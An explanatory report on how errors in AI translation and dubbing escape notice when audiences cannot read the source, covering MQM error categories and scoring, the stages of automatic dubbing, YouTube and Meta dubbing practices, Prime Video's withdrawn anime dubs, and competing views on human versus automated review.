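# Overseeing AI translation and dubbing when the audience cannot read the source

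## Who can check a translation, and how its errors are classified

AI translation uses software, today mostly large language models like those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to turn text or speech in one language into another. People use it to read foreign websites and messages. Companies, hospitals and public bodies use it to publish leaflets, product pages and videos in languages their staff do not speak. AI dubbing software recognises the speech in a video, translates it and synthesises a new voice track. Most recipients do not know the original language, so they can judge whether a translation reads well but cannot directly check whether it is accurate.

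Suppose an English-speaking hospital writes a leaflet with the line "Do not stop taking the tablets if you feel better," and a translation system turns this into Spanish as "Deje de tomar los comprimidos si se siente mejor." The spelling and grammar are correct, and the tone suits a leaflet for patients. But the system has dropped the "No" at the start, so the Spanish means "Stop taking the tablets if you feel better." A Spanish speaker has no reason to doubt this advice, since patients may stop some medicines once their symptoms go.

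Translators call the original text the source and the translation the target. The fault in the leaflet is an accuracy error, which is a difference in meaning between the two. This one is an omission; mistranslations and additions are also accuracy errors. A fluency error, such as bad grammar or a misspelling, can be seen by reading only the target, and the Spanish line has none. Older papers write "adequacy" for accuracy, and Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, trace the terms "adequacy" and "fluency" to a 1993 evaluation scheme. The tablet sentence is a misleading translation, because it reads well and makes sense but differs in meaning from the source. It is also a critical error, which is an accuracy error that could do serious harm.

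Working translators come across real cases of this sort. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish news report that draws on the BBC, describes an AI translation of a medical text that changed the Greek letter μ, for "micro", to "milli", making the dose a thousand times too high. Carol Bereuter, the medical translator who saw it, told the BBC that such errors are now much harder to spot because the surrounding text sounds natural. Ariella Baltié, a legal translator, found that the French formula "Madame X, épouse Y", which identifies a woman as the wife of Y, had become a sentence about X getting married.

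### Author, publisher and audience

Three parties have a stake in the hospital leaflet. The author wrote the English and knows what it should mean. The publisher, here the hospital, gives the Spanish version to the audience, its patients. The author and publisher may well be the same person, but it is useful to separate the roles because all three parties may lack the knowledge needed to catch an error.

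The audience cannot read the source, but people more easily overlook that the publisher often cannot read the target. The hospital's staff understand the English but can recognize only the name of the medicine in the Spanish file. When both conditions hold, nobody between the doctor and the patient can compare the two sentences, even though a bilingual person would see the problem in a few seconds.

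The publisher is still much better placed than the audience to check the translation. The hospital knows that it chose to use a translation system, while a patient may not even know that the leaflet is a translation. Hospital staff also know which lines in the leaflet would be dangerous if mistranslated, and the hospital can usually pay someone who reads both languages to check them, at least for widely spoken languages.

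When a platform publishes a translation, probably no one there has read either text. Holderness (2026), in *Trust tech translation?*, describes a story that BBC Cymru Fyw, the BBC's Welsh-language news service, posted on Facebook. Facebook's English translation said that two farmers had completed an "ethnic harvesting challenge" and raised money in memory of "two of the victims". According to a Welsh-reading user of the social network Bluesky, the story was about a 24-hour sheep-shearing marathon for charity. Holderness found that more plausible but could not check it either, and so asked for a Welsh speaker to confirm. The nonsense phrase made the translation suspect. If the system had written "a harvesting challenge", an English reader would have had little reason to ask anyone about it.

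People who paste a foreign page into a translation app act as both publisher and audience. Unlike the patient, they know that a machine produced the text. They account for a very large share of machine translation use. When Google marked twenty years of Google Translate in April 2026, it reported around a trillion words a month across Translate, Search and its two camera and screen search tools, with more than a billion people asking for translation help each month. Direct sales of machine translation are small by comparison. Colliander, citing the BBC, gives an estimate of 1.4 billion dollars for 2025, excluding ordinary AI subscriptions. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that 99.97 percent of machine translation users are not professional translators.

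One company's output of a trillion words would take a billion hours to check if bilingual revisers compared source and target at 1,000 words an hour. That is a month's full-time work for about six million people. Whatever the rules, most AI translation will reach its audience without a person having compared it with the source, and any proposal for oversight has to account for this.

### Why a wrong translation can read well

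A language model writes a translation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the source text and an instruction to translate it, the model computes a probability for every token that could come first in the translation. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the translation, and runs the model again on the source and the unfinished translation, repeating this until the translation is complete.

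Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, mostly ordinary writing with only a small share of translations. The probabilities therefore heavily favour wording that a competent writer of the target language would use. They also depend on the source, which is usually enough to preserve the meaning. But the basic procedure doesn't compare the finished sentence with the source. Once the hospital's Spanish line has begun with "Deje" instead of "No deje", the rest reads as smoothly as it would in the correct version. Older translation software tended to produce broken grammar along with wrong meanings, and the broken grammar put readers on their guard.

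According to Colliander, François Yvon, a research director at the French national research centre CNRS, told the BBC that what is probably right is not the same as what is right. Yvon expects systems in which several models check one another's work, and thinks the real breakthrough will come when a system can also mark where its output is uncertain.

AI translations can still be good on average. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main annual comparison, and most of the 36 systems submitted in 2025 used language models. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that translations by human professionals reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that people judged. The organisers deliberately chose difficult texts, but on subjects that annotators could judge without specialist knowledge,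 such as news, social media posts and fiction, so the result has little bearing on dosage instructions or contracts. The ranking also averages over many passages, so a top-ranked system can still, on rare occasions, omit a "not".

### The seven error types of MQM

Working out which errors an audience can find requires a list of error types. The usual one is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of an EU-funded project in 2014 and was adopted by WMT in 2021. The MQM Council, a volunteer group of specialists, maintains it. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) sets out the current version, which has seven top-level types, each with subtypes. Accuracy, for instance, includes omission, addition and mistranslation. Mistranslation in turn includes false friends (words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning)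 and content the software invented. Evaluators pick the subtypes that suit their job. The scheme applies to both human and machine translation.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the source, whether or not the source is true. *Critical error categories and examples*, Specia's guidelines for professional translators marking up machine translations, includes the example of a sentence that says it is safe to walk around Mexico City alone late at night. The advice may be dangerous, but a translation that keeps it is correct, and an evaluator should mark no error.

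MQM sorts errors by what has gone wrong. The last column of the table below, which shows who could notice each error, is an addition to the scheme. The rows run from errors that anyone can see in the target to errors that people usually find only by comparing it with the source. The examples for linguistic conventions and style come from Specia's guidelines, the terminology example is another that Baltié found, and the rest are invented.

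| Error type | What it covers | Example | Trace in the target alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic conventions | Grammar, spelling, punctuation | "They was expecting a report" | Yes |
| Design and markup | Layout, formatting, links | A warning that runs off the edge of its box | Yes, in most cases |
| Style | Awkward or unidiomatic wording, wrong tone | "We thanked him with heart", for "heartily" | Usually |
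| Audience appropriateness | Content that does not suit the readers | "Myocardial infarction" in a leaflet for patients, where the source has "heart attack" | Usually |
| Locale conventions | Local formats for dates, numbers, addresses | 4 March written as 04/03 for American readers, who take it for April 3 | Sometimes: 25/03 would give itself away |
| Terminology | The wrong technical term, or inconsistent terms | French "demandeur", the claimant in a lawsuit, translated as "requester" | Sometimes, to a reader who knows the field |
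| Accuracy | Meaning that differs from the source | "Do not stop taking the tablets" becomes "Stop taking the tablets" | Usually none |

The order is approximate because much depends on the particular error. A paragraph left untranslated is an accuracy error, but any reader will notice it. A missing comma is a linguistic conventions error, but it can change what a sentence means. Most formatting errors are visible, but a reader who hasn't seen the source won't know that a warning has lost its bold type.

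An accuracy error is easier for the audience to notice when the wrong meaning is also an unlikely one. Specia's guidelines define five groups of critical error: changes involving abusive language, health and safety, names, negation or sentiment, and numbers. In one example, "Wash your hands, or you will catch the coronavirus" becomes an instruction to shake hands, which would make most readers stop and wonder. Other examples seem normal in translation: a driver who should go 20 kilometres reads 20 miles, a meeting at 8am moves to 8pm, and a new LG phone becomes a Samsung. Names, figures and negations are short, and swapping or dropping one mostly leaves the grammar intact, so they are the obvious place to look for misleading translations. The University of Geneva's Transius centre lists "opposite meaning" and "incorrect data" as separate accuracy errors, alongside omissions and additions.

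Conversely, a translation can look wrong in a word-by-word comparison and still be sound. Specia's guidelines accept a translation that turns 0 degrees Celsius into 32 degrees Fahrenheit, because the number changed along with the unit. They also accept "I did not say this" as a translation of "I never said this", because the weaker negation keeps the main point. A check that only looks for matching numbers or a matching "never" would raise false alarms in these cases, and someone would need to review them.

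### Severity and the total score

An error's type doesn't show how serious it is, so MQM evaluators also give every error a severity, and a formula converts the severities into a score. The formula researchers use most comes from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021). For that paper, the team at Google had professional translators mark errors in ten translations, human and machine, of each of two WMT test sets, one English to German and one Chinese to English.

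Their scheme has three levels. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, because the meaning changes significantly or because the error sits in a prominent place. A minor error is one that readers would notice but that would not mislead them. Neutral remarks record a reviewer's own preference. A major error costs 5 points, a minor error 1 point and a neutral remark nothing. Minor punctuation slips cost only 0.1, since they are easy to fix and leave the meaning alone. A passage so garbled that the annotator cannot pick out separate errors costs 25. Leaving that last case aside, the penalty for a passage is

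5 × (major errors) + 1 × (minor errors) + 0.1 × (minor punctuation errors),

averaged over the annotators, and a lower figure is better. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, still used the weights 5, 1 and 0.1 in October 2026.

Under this formula, two Spanish versions of the hospital's leaflet can get the same penalty even though only one is dangerous. The first has five awkward phrases, but all its instructions are correct. Each phrase is a minor style error, so the penalty is 5 × 1 = 5. The second reads well but omits the "not", which could lead a patient to stop treatment. Its penalty is 1 × 5 = 5. With a sixth awkward phrase in the first version, the dangerous one would score better. Averaging can hide the danger further. If one of three annotators misses the omission, the second version's penalty falls from 5 to about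 3.3.

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and settled on 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking of systems and the power to tell them apart. The weight is used to compare translation systems over thousands of passages. They did not derive it from the harm that a major error does, so a publisher who reads it as a measure of safety is misusing it.

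Many MQM schemes have a fourth level, critical, for errors that make the whole text unfit for its purpose or risk serious physical, financial or reputational harm. Freitag and colleagues left it out because what counts as critical depends on how the text is used, and they expected annotators of general material to disagree widely about it. Their concern is reasonable. *Preliminary Stage*, part of an online MQM tutorial, also notes that an error may be critical in one translation project and minor in another. A missing "not" that is a nuisance in a hotel review could be critical in a hospital. Without the fourth level, a widely used research score has no separate category for the errors a hospital most needs to know about.

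Commercial practice keeps the critical level. Lommel and colleagues give default weights of 0, 1, 5 and 25 for neutral, minor, major and critical errors. (An older version of the standard recommended 0, 1, 10 and 100.) *What is MQM*, a help page from the translation software company Smartling, uses a dropped negation in terms and conditions as its example of an error with a weight of 25. Under the default weights, the elegant leaflet gets 25 penalty points and the clumsy one gets 5, which correctly rates the elegant leaflet as worse.

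Even with a heavier weight for critical errors, a translation that contains one may pass, because companies usually divide the penalty by the length of the text. In an example from Lommel and colleagues, a translation passes if it collects no more than 10 penalty points per thousand words. Suppose the tablet sentence is the only error in a 5,000-word patient handbook. Its 25 penalty points work out to 5 per thousand words, so the handbook passes. One critical error counts for less in a longer document. Lommel and colleagues note that many quality systems add a separate rule, presumably for this reason, that a single critical error fails the whole text. Such a rule protects the patient more than any choice of weights, but it still depends on somebody finding the error.

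Error totals also mislead because most errors are harmless. John Zimmerman, whose Swiss non-profit Open Knowledge Association translates Wikipedia articles with AI, studied 119 articles in ten language pairs. Between 5 and 6 percent of the errors changed the meaning of the original, according to Colliander's report. With errors weighted by severity in the study by Freitag and colleagues, about 70 percent of the best machine systems' penalty points came from accuracy errors, the category an audience is least able to see. These errors accounted for 1.40 of 2.02 points per passage for the best system into German, and 3.71 of 5.03 for the best from Chinese into English. Those systems date from 2020, before the present language models, and the proportions may have changed since.

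All these figures rest on the judgement of people who read both languages, and they often disagree. Almaghout and colleagues compared independent rounds of human MQM marking on WMT texts from 2023, using F1, a measure that is 1 when two annotators mark exactly the same errors and 0 when they have none in common. F1 was 0.51 for marking overlapping stretches of text, whatever the error's type or severity. It was 0.45 for major errors, 0.33 for minor ones and 0.36 for omissions. Lommel and colleagues attribute low agreement on single sentences to the ambiguity of language itself, and argue that trained evaluators converge over longer samples. They are probably right about the score for a long document, but that is not much use to a hospital with one dangerous sentence. The lost "not" is a far clearer case than most, which fits with the higher agreement on major errors, but 0.45 is still too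 low for people whose judgement is the reference for every other kind of check.

Full MQM marking is slow and needs trained experts. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler method, in which annotators highlight each error in the translation and mark it as minor or major, without naming its type, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. Because annotators judge the score themselves rather than adding up the errors, they can give a very low score to a passage whose only error is a missing "not".

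### Ways to check

MQM and Error Span Annotation measure quality, usually on a sample, and someone else has to make the corrections. Three other methods will matter to a publisher with a leaflet to send out. In post-editing, a person compares the machine output with the source and corrects it. Quality estimation uses software to predict how good a translation is, or which words in it are wrong, without a human translation for comparison. *Rubric-as-Experts* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats finding the exact wrong words as the harder task. Back-translation puts the translation back into the source language, so that someone who knows only that language can compare the two versions. The hospital would get "Stop taking the tablets if you feel better" and could see what was missing, as long as the second translation was itself correct.

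## How AI dubbing works and where its errors enter

Suppose the hospital also films a nurse giving the advice in its leaflet, and uses software to dub the video into Spanish. The software translated the leaflet from written English, but for the video it first has to work out what the nurse said, then translate her words, then turn the Spanish into speech that fits the picture. Each extra step can change the message, and the patient will still hear a fluent Spanish voice.

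*Explaining auto dubbing* (Rijo, 2026) traces the usual design to a January 2020 paper by researchers at Amazon. Their system had four stages: speech recognition, translation, speech synthesis, and rendering, which mixes the new voice into the soundtrack. Commercial products still follow this order, and some add a fifth stage that alters the speaker's mouth in the video.

### Speech recognition

The first stage turns the nurse's speech into text. Suppose she tells viewers, "You can't stop taking the tablets just because you feel better." In quick speech the "t" of "can't" nearly disappears, so the software may write "can". The translation stage then receives a grammatical English sentence with the opposite meaning and translates it correctly. Somebody would have to listen to the recording again to find the error, because the Spanish matches the English transcript.

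Numbers that sound alike, such as "fifteen" and "fifty", carry the same risk. Google's *Use automatic dubbing*, a help page for people who post videos on YouTube, lists accents, dialects, mispronunciations and background noise as causes of errors, and notes that proper nouns, idioms and jargon can be hard to translate. Recognition software sometimes writes words that nobody said, typically during silence or noise, and the later stages translate and voice them. If the creator has declared the wrong original language, the dubs may be mistranslated throughout.

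Cleaning up a noisy recording first may help, but *Fix the Source Speech Before You Caption, Dub, or Clip* (Harmon, 2026) advises producers to check that the clean-up has not changed what someone said.

When several people talk, the software also has to work out who said what. Meta (2025) limits its dubbing tool on Facebook to two speakers and asks them not to talk over each other. If a patient in the hospital's video says, "I stopped taking them after a week," and the dub gives the line to the nurse, every word is correct, but the patient's mistake sounds like something the nurse does.

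The hospital could check only the recognition stage without help. Its staff speak English, so they could read the English transcript while watching the video and correct any errors before the software translated it.

### Translation against the clock

Unlike a line in a leaflet, a dubbed line has to fit roughly into the time the original speaker took. If the Spanish is too long, the system can shorten the text, speed up the voice or let the speech run over. Only shortening removes meaning. If the nurse says, "Do not stop taking the tablets, even if you feel better, unless your doctor tells you to," a shorter version could drop the last clause and still sound complete. A patient whose doctor had changed the prescription might then be unsure whether to follow the doctor or the video.

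According to Rijo, Amazon's 2020 system controlled the length of the translation and aligned it with the rhythm of the original speech. YouTube evidently also speeds up voices, since Google excludes videos in which people talk so fast that the sped-up dub would be impossible to listen to.

Human dubbers have the same problem, and they seem to solve it mostly by letting their timing differ from the original actor's. In *Dubbing in Practice*, Brannon, Virkar and Thompson (2022) analysed 35.68 hours of Amazon's English-language shows, each with professional Spanish and German dubs. For each line, they divided the time both the original actor and the dubbing actor were speaking by the time either was. A perfect match would give 1, and the average was 0.66. In 4.3 percent of lines, the two voices didn't overlap at all. The match was barely closer when the speaker's mouth was visible (0.68) than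 when it was not (0.66).

The dubbing actors did not rush to catch up, either. Their speaking rate varied less from line to line than the original actors' did, with a standard deviation of about 1.25 words per second compared with about 1.47.

The evidence that dubbers protected the meaning is weaker. Brannon and colleagues scored the translations with two quality estimation programs and found no significant difference between lines with and without a visible mouth. They concluded that dubbers were not sacrificing translation quality to meet the other demands. But the timing was hardly any tighter in the lines with a visible mouth, so there was little reason for those translations to be worse. The comparison also could not detect a loss of meaning that affected all lines equally. In an earlier study, from 2020, Karakanta and colleagues used a different method and found lower quality when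 the speaker was on screen.

Brannon and colleagues found that, in professional dubs, the ratio of the translation's length to the original's was only weakly related to how well the dubbed speech overlapped with the original speech (a correlation of 0.28). Developers of dubbing systems had often required a translation to stay within 10 percent of the original's length in characters, assuming that text of equal length takes equal time to say. At least 69 percent of on-screen lines in each language of the professional dubs broke that limit. A system that enforces it may therefore cut words for very little gain in timing.

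Professional dubbers change meanings on purpose. Brannon and colleagues repeat an example from the dubbing scholar Frederic Chaume, in which an omelette that viewers cannot see becomes a pie because "pie" fits the actor's lip movements better. Under MQM, this would count as a mistranslation, though it does no harm in a drama. The person adapting a dubbing script can choose which details to give up because they know what is on the screen and what matters to the plot. A program that shortens a line to save half a second may have no information about what is on the screen or whether the nurse's last clause matters.

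### The new voice

The third stage turns the translated text into speech, using a stock synthetic voice or a clone of the speaker's own. Even when the wording is right, the delivery can change the message. If the nurse says, "I didn't tell you to stop taking them," with the stress on "I", she implies that somebody else did. With the stress on "stop", she implies that she told the patient something different, perhaps to take fewer. A flat reading loses this distinction, and stress on the wrong word conveys the wrong meaning.

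Human actors carry some of this across. Brannon and colleagues matched each English word with its translation and found that when a word was spoken with higher pitch or more energy than the rest of its line, its translation tended to be as well. The correlations were small, at around 0.1, but practically zero for unmatched words. A pipeline that passes only text between stages can't do this, because the transcript doesn't record how the nurse spoke.

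YouTube's early dubs had this weakness. In April 2025, YouTube's guidance to creators, cited by Rijo, said that the dubs did not transfer the tone and emotion of the original audio. YouTube has since added Expressive Speech, which copies the speaker's pitch and intonation, and turned it on in eight languages in February 2026. This should make the nurse sound less like a machine, but the stress may still fall on the wrong Spanish word, because word order differs between languages.

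### Mixing and lip sync

Rendering lays the new voice over the music and background sound, which software has separated from the original speech. This stage determines when viewers hear each sentence but doesn't change the wording. If the nurse holds up one box of tablets and then another, and the Spanish runs a few seconds late, viewers can hear "this one twice a day" while seeing the wrong box.

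Lip sync edits the video to match the dubbed audio. YouTube's product lead for dubbing, Buddhika Kottahachchi, has described "intricate pixel-level changes" to the speaker's mouth, according to Rijo. In ordinary human dubs, Brannon and colleagues found the same mouth shape in the original and the dub for only about 12 percent of on-screen speaking time. Viewers may not mind the mismatch much, but it is a constant sign that they are hearing a translation, and lip sync removes that sign.

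### How the errors add up

Suppose that recognition, translation and synthesis each handle 95 percent of sentences correctly. (The figure is only for illustration.) If a failure at one stage has no bearing on failures at the others, the share of sentences that come through all three intact is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86.

In a video of 100 sentences, about 14 would contain an error, compared with 5 for a single stage.

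Failures are probably not independent, because a sentence that someone mumbles over traffic noise, full of names and slang, is hard both to transcribe and to translate. If all three stages failed on the same five sentences in 100, 95 would be right, and if no two stages failed on the same sentence, 85 would be right. The 86 percent is therefore close to the worst case for stages of this quality, and a real system would probably do somewhat better. A later stage can also correct an earlier error. Given "take two tablets with a glass of what her", a language model will very likely translate it as if it said "water".

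Errors in one sentence of a dub often come with errors in others. Software that mishears a drug's name once is likely to mishear it again in the same video, and a wrong language setting affects every sentence. Errors therefore concentrate in certain videos, so many videos are better than the average and a few are much worse. A hospital that checks one of its dubs and finds it good learns fairly little about the next one, especially if the next speaker has a different accent.

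### What viewers lose with the original voice

AI subtitles go through the same first two stages, so they can contain the same misheard words and mistranslations, but they leave the original voice in place. A Spanish patient with a little school English who hears "Do not stop" while reading "Deje de tomar" ("Stop taking") might notice the mismatch. A dub replaces the English, so the patient no longer hears the mismatch. On YouTube the patient can switch back to the original track, but has to suspect a problem first.

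Viewers can still notice some errors from the picture, such as the wrong grammatical gender, but they can't see that a "not" is missing. Spanish speakers say "estoy cansado" or "estoy cansada" for "I'm tired" depending on whether they are male or female, and the English doesn't indicate which one a translation system should use. Brannon and colleagues point out that such mistakes matter more in a dub because the audience can often see and hear who is talking.

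Corbett (2026) reports in *Here's Why You Might Be Hearing AI Voice-Overs On YouTube* that AI dubs particularly annoy people outside English-speaking countries who know English well and would rather hear the original. Many international users have complained of poor translations and poor voices. YouTube lets viewers list the languages they understand, and then plays videos in those languages undubbed. But viewers who use this setting no longer hear the dubs, and they are the people most likely to catch mistakes in them.

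A cloned voice makes the remaining audience's position worse because patients hear any mistranslation in the nurse's own voice. With a stock voice, they can tell that she isn't the one speaking, and they may blame the translation if the advice seems odd. Lip sync makes the dub more convincing by matching her mouth to the translated words. In *Expanding Translations to More Languages to Help You Reach Bigger Audiences*, Instagram promises creators that "it looks like you're actually speaking the language". Meta labels the reels (short videos) that it translates, but a label on the whole video does not show which sentence was mistranslated. If the nurse knows no Spanish, she cannot notice the mistake by listening to the dub.

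YouTube warned creators early on that a translation might not be quite right, or that the dubbed voice might not accurately represent the original speaker. Listeners can easily hear that a stock voice isn't the speaker's, but a good voice clone could sound exactly like the speaker and still misrepresent her advice.

### How YouTube and Meta run it

YouTube (2026) reports that millions of channels use automatic dubbing, and that in December 2025 more than 6 million people a day watched at least ten minutes of dubbed video. Meta's *Introducing Creator Assistant, Plus More Languages For AI Translations on Facebook* reports that over half a billion people a week watch AI-translated videos on Facebook. The two counts are not comparable, since YouTube's leaves out anyone who watched for less than ten minutes, and neither measures how often the dubs are right.

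The table compares the two systems, mainly on the basis of the companies' own pages for creators.

| | YouTube | Meta (Facebook and Instagram) |
|---|---|---|
| How dubbing starts | On by default for eligible creators | The creator turns it on before publishing a reel |
| Review before publication | Only if the creator chooses manual publishing | Only if the creator chooses to review |
| What a creator can do about a bad dub | Unpublish or delete it, or upload another; no editing | Reject or delete it |
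| Voice | Synthetic, with the speaker's intonation in some languages | The creator's own, cloned |
| Lip sync | Experimental, for selected channels | Optional |
| What a viewer can do | Switch to the original track or list preferred languages | Choose "Don't translate" |

YouTube supports 27 languages, but not in every combination. Google lists 20 languages into which it dubs English, but it dubs most other languages only into English. Meta's count is uncertain. *Instagram Reels adds more AI translations* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, put the number for reels at 14, while a Meta press release put it at 18.

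Both companies let creators review dubs. On YouTube the nurse can play the Spanish dub and read its transcript but, like the hospital's staff with the leaflet, she may not know the language. An earlier version of Google's help page told creators that they, "or someone who speaks the target language", could review dubs before publication. A reviewer who speaks the language would help the hospital, but an English video could need reviewers for up to 20 languages.

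Nobody can edit a dub on YouTube, so if a competent reviewer finds one bad sentence, the hospital must withdraw the whole Spanish track, replace it with one of its own, or publish the track with the error. Correcting the declared language makes YouTube generate the dub again, but that only helps if the setting was wrong. YouTube says it is building tools to let creators adjust their dubs. According to 9to5Mac (2025), creators on Meta's platforms can also report translation errors to the company.

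Google says that it may regenerate dubs over time to improve their quality, so patients may later hear different Spanish from what a reviewer approved. The new version will probably be better on average, but it could get a sentence wrong that the old one got right. Live video leaves no time for review. *Made On YouTube 2026 Event Unveils Major AI Upgrades* (Qureshi, 2026) reported that in September YouTube had announced real-time dubbing of live streams.

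The defaults matter more than the options, since most creators will probably leave the settings alone. YouTube encourages this by telling creators in its post that after the first set-up "there isn't much for a creator to do". Meta requires creators to turn dubbing on, so they at least know a translation exists. On YouTube, a small clinic could publish its advice in 20 languages without deciding to.

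### Prime Video's anime dubs

In late November 2025, viewers of Amazon's Prime Video noticed that several Japanese animated titles had soundtracks marked "AI beta". Hodgkins reported in *Amazon Streamed AI English Dubs on Banana Fish* that the series *Banana Fish* and *Pet* and the film *No Game, No Life Zero* had them in English and Latin American Spanish. *Vinland Saga* had one in Spanish only. Within days Amazon had removed all of these tracks except the Spanish one for *Vinland Saga*.

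Amazon had announced in March that "human expertise" would provide quality control for its AI dubs, according to Ars Technica's *Prime Video pulls eerily emotionless AI-generated anime dubs after complaints*. Amazon did not comment on the removals. The publisher Kadokawa told Hodgkins's outlet, Anime News Network, that it had not approved an AI dub of *No Game, No Life Zero* in any form. Sentai Filmworks, which had released the film with a human English dub in 2017, said it had not known about the AI version in advance. Prime Video's end credits still listed the cast of Sentai's dub, who had not voiced the AI version.

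The complaints were mostly about the acting. In a post quoted by Aftermath, the voice actor Nick Huber called the *Banana Fish* dub lifeless and its intonation wrong. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Quietly Removes AI-Generated English Dub from Anime Shows Following Fan Backlash* describes criticism of flat intonation and inconsistent pronunciation. Others objected to any use of AI. Engadget's *Amazon halts AI anime dub 'beta' after widespread ridicule* includes one protest that a rushed schedule could not excuse it, since the show was nearly eight years old. Stuff (2025) called the dubs emotionless and "often simply incorrect", which may refer to the meaning or only to the pronunciation.

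This doesn't show that the translations were accurate, since most English-speaking viewers cannot follow the Japanese. They could still check the dub more easily than the hospital's patients could check their translations, because *Banana Fish* had been on Prime Video with English subtitles since 2018. Fans could compare the two and had a fair chance of noticing a glaring mistranslation. But the dubs were removed so quickly because of faults that any English speaker could hear, and better voices would have drawn far fewer complaints whether or not the translation was accurate.

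## Four views on how AI translation should be overseen

The hospital's leaflet misled its patients because nobody compared the Spanish with the English. People who study or practise translation widely agree that skipping this check is dangerous, but they disagree about who should do it and whether every text needs it. Professional associations want a qualified person to review any translation that matters. Many researchers who evaluate translation systems want software to check everything and pass the doubtful parts to people. Some scholars think the audience should know when they are reading machine output and how far to rely on it. Others put access first, because most text would otherwise go untranslated.

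### Professional review of every translation that matters

The *ATA Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, which the American Translators Association's board approved in May 2025, says that one of the greatest dangers of AI translations is that they "may appear accurate to the general observer". It adds that quality varies widely between languages, and that users may not know this. The association argues that in health care, law, finance and the public sector, only a trained professional who knows both the languages and the subject can make sure a translation is accurate.

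The Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), a British professional body, thinks this argument still holds as AI improves. It expects errors to become harder to spot, especially in English, and worries about mistakes in numbers, names, terms, and who did what to whom. If a hospital's last fifty leaflets were fine, its staff have little reason to suspect the next one. Dom Hebblethwaite, CIOL's head of membership, calls unsupervised AI translation in public services "unacceptably risky".

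The International Federation of Translators (FIT), whose member associations represent more than 65,000 practitioners, holds the same view. In a 2024 paper in its *Position and Discussion Papers*, it firmly opposes replacing human interpreters with machine output that nobody supervises or revises. In *Beyond the Hype*, Parrilla Gómez and Postigo Pinazo (2026) argue that AI still cannot replace people in high-stakes public services such as courts and hospitals.

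CIOL's *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts* summarises a June 2025 meeting in the UK Parliament at which Federico Federici of University College London answered the objection that there is far too much text to review. He distinguished translation for an immediate need from "preventative" translation of documents that a service knows it will use. AI may be the only option in an emergency, but Federici saw no excuse for leaving standard patient information and consent forms without a professional translation. Stephen Hibbs of Queen Mary University of London called such documents "anchors of stability". Patients can show them to their families, and interpreters can rely on them for difficult medical terms. Hibbs and Federici have worked on translating a nationally approved chemotherapy consent form that existed only in English and Welsh.

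When a translation is reused, this kind of review takes little time per reader. At 1,000 words an hour, a reviser needs half an hour for a 500-word leaflet. If 10,000 patients read it, that is less than a fifth of a second per patient. Vieira (2026) reasons similarly in *Translate*, a book on access to critical services, and sees very few good reasons to use machine translation at all where a text is stable, reusable, not urgent and may have legal force for many people.

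The associations represent people who earn their living from this work, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But they do not argue that their members should do all translation. The American Translators Association describes AI as very useful for predictable, low-risk content and for drafts that an expert will revise. In an earlier statement, from December 2023, it contrasted a diner using an app to get the gist of a menu with a patient facing a critical medical decision. Some institutions that supply translations on a large scale agree with the associations. CdT, the translation centre for the European Union's agencies, considers people indispensable for checking and adjusting AI output.

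### Software checks everything and people check the doubtful parts

A program can compare every sentence of a translation with its source much faster than a person can. Supporters of automatic checking want to use such programs to choose which passages a reviser checks. In the simplest design, quality estimation software scores each sentence, and a person reads only those that score below a threshold.

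Suppose a hospital group has 10,000 translated sentences, of which 100 contain a serious error, and its reviser has time to read 1,000. A random selection would contain about 10 of the errors. If the software flags 1,000 sentences and these include 90 of the errors, the reviser can find up to 90 in the same time. The other 10 go out unread. (The figures are invented, and everything depends on how well real software does.)

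Some researchers train software to look only for critical errors. In *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) had language models judge, yes or no, whether a translation changes the meaning in a way that matters. A translation that drops a "not" should then fail. They imagine models that flag risky translations in real time, so that journalists, charities and public institutions can check them before publication. They also note that AI translation now reaches people through earphones and smart glasses, where a human reviser could hardly step in. But they want to keep people in the workflow, because software raises false alarms and its users may trust it too readily.

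A useful flag can be very simple. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of AI translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen, reports that critical errors clustered around technical terms, such as names of body parts and diseases, that are rare or absent in the surviving literary texts. It therefore suggests counting how often each word occurs in those texts and sending passages with rare words to an expert. A hospital could do something similar with drug names. However, this method would not flag the tablet sentence, because every word in it is common.

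*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) shows how a team combined software and human review to translate benchmarks, which are sets of test questions for language models, into Indian languages on a large scale. Software scored each translation, corrected the poor ones and scored them again. Native speakers then reviewed every item that still scored below 98, plus a random 20 percent of those that had passed. The random sample lets the team estimate how often the software accepts a bad translation, which they could not do by reviewing only the low-scoring items.

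Other designs leave people out. *RouteLMT* (2026) describes systems in which a small model translates first and sentences with low quality scores go to a larger model. In a paper at the 2026 conference of the European Association for Machine Translation, researchers pooled several language models' verdicts on whether a translation was free of major and critical errors, and concluded that companies could feasibly automate the whole decision about what to publish. In tcworld's *A practical guide to machine translation quality prediction*, ModelFront, which sells such software, promises only to save people from reading millions of passages they would have left unchanged.

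The amount of human review in these systems thus depends on a threshold that somebody has to set. A stricter threshold lets fewer bad sentences through but sends the reviser more good ones. The people who set it need to know the consequences of an error, which a score does not measure.

### An audience that knows what it is reading

Much machine translation has no publisher who could hire a reviser or install a checking program. A tenant who pastes a landlord's message into an app is the only person who can decide how far to trust the result. Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues (2025) focus on such users in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*. The twenty authors, from translation studies, human-computer interaction and machine translation, want systems that help users weigh risks against benefits. They worry both about people who trust a bad translation and about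 people who avoid a tool that would have helped them.

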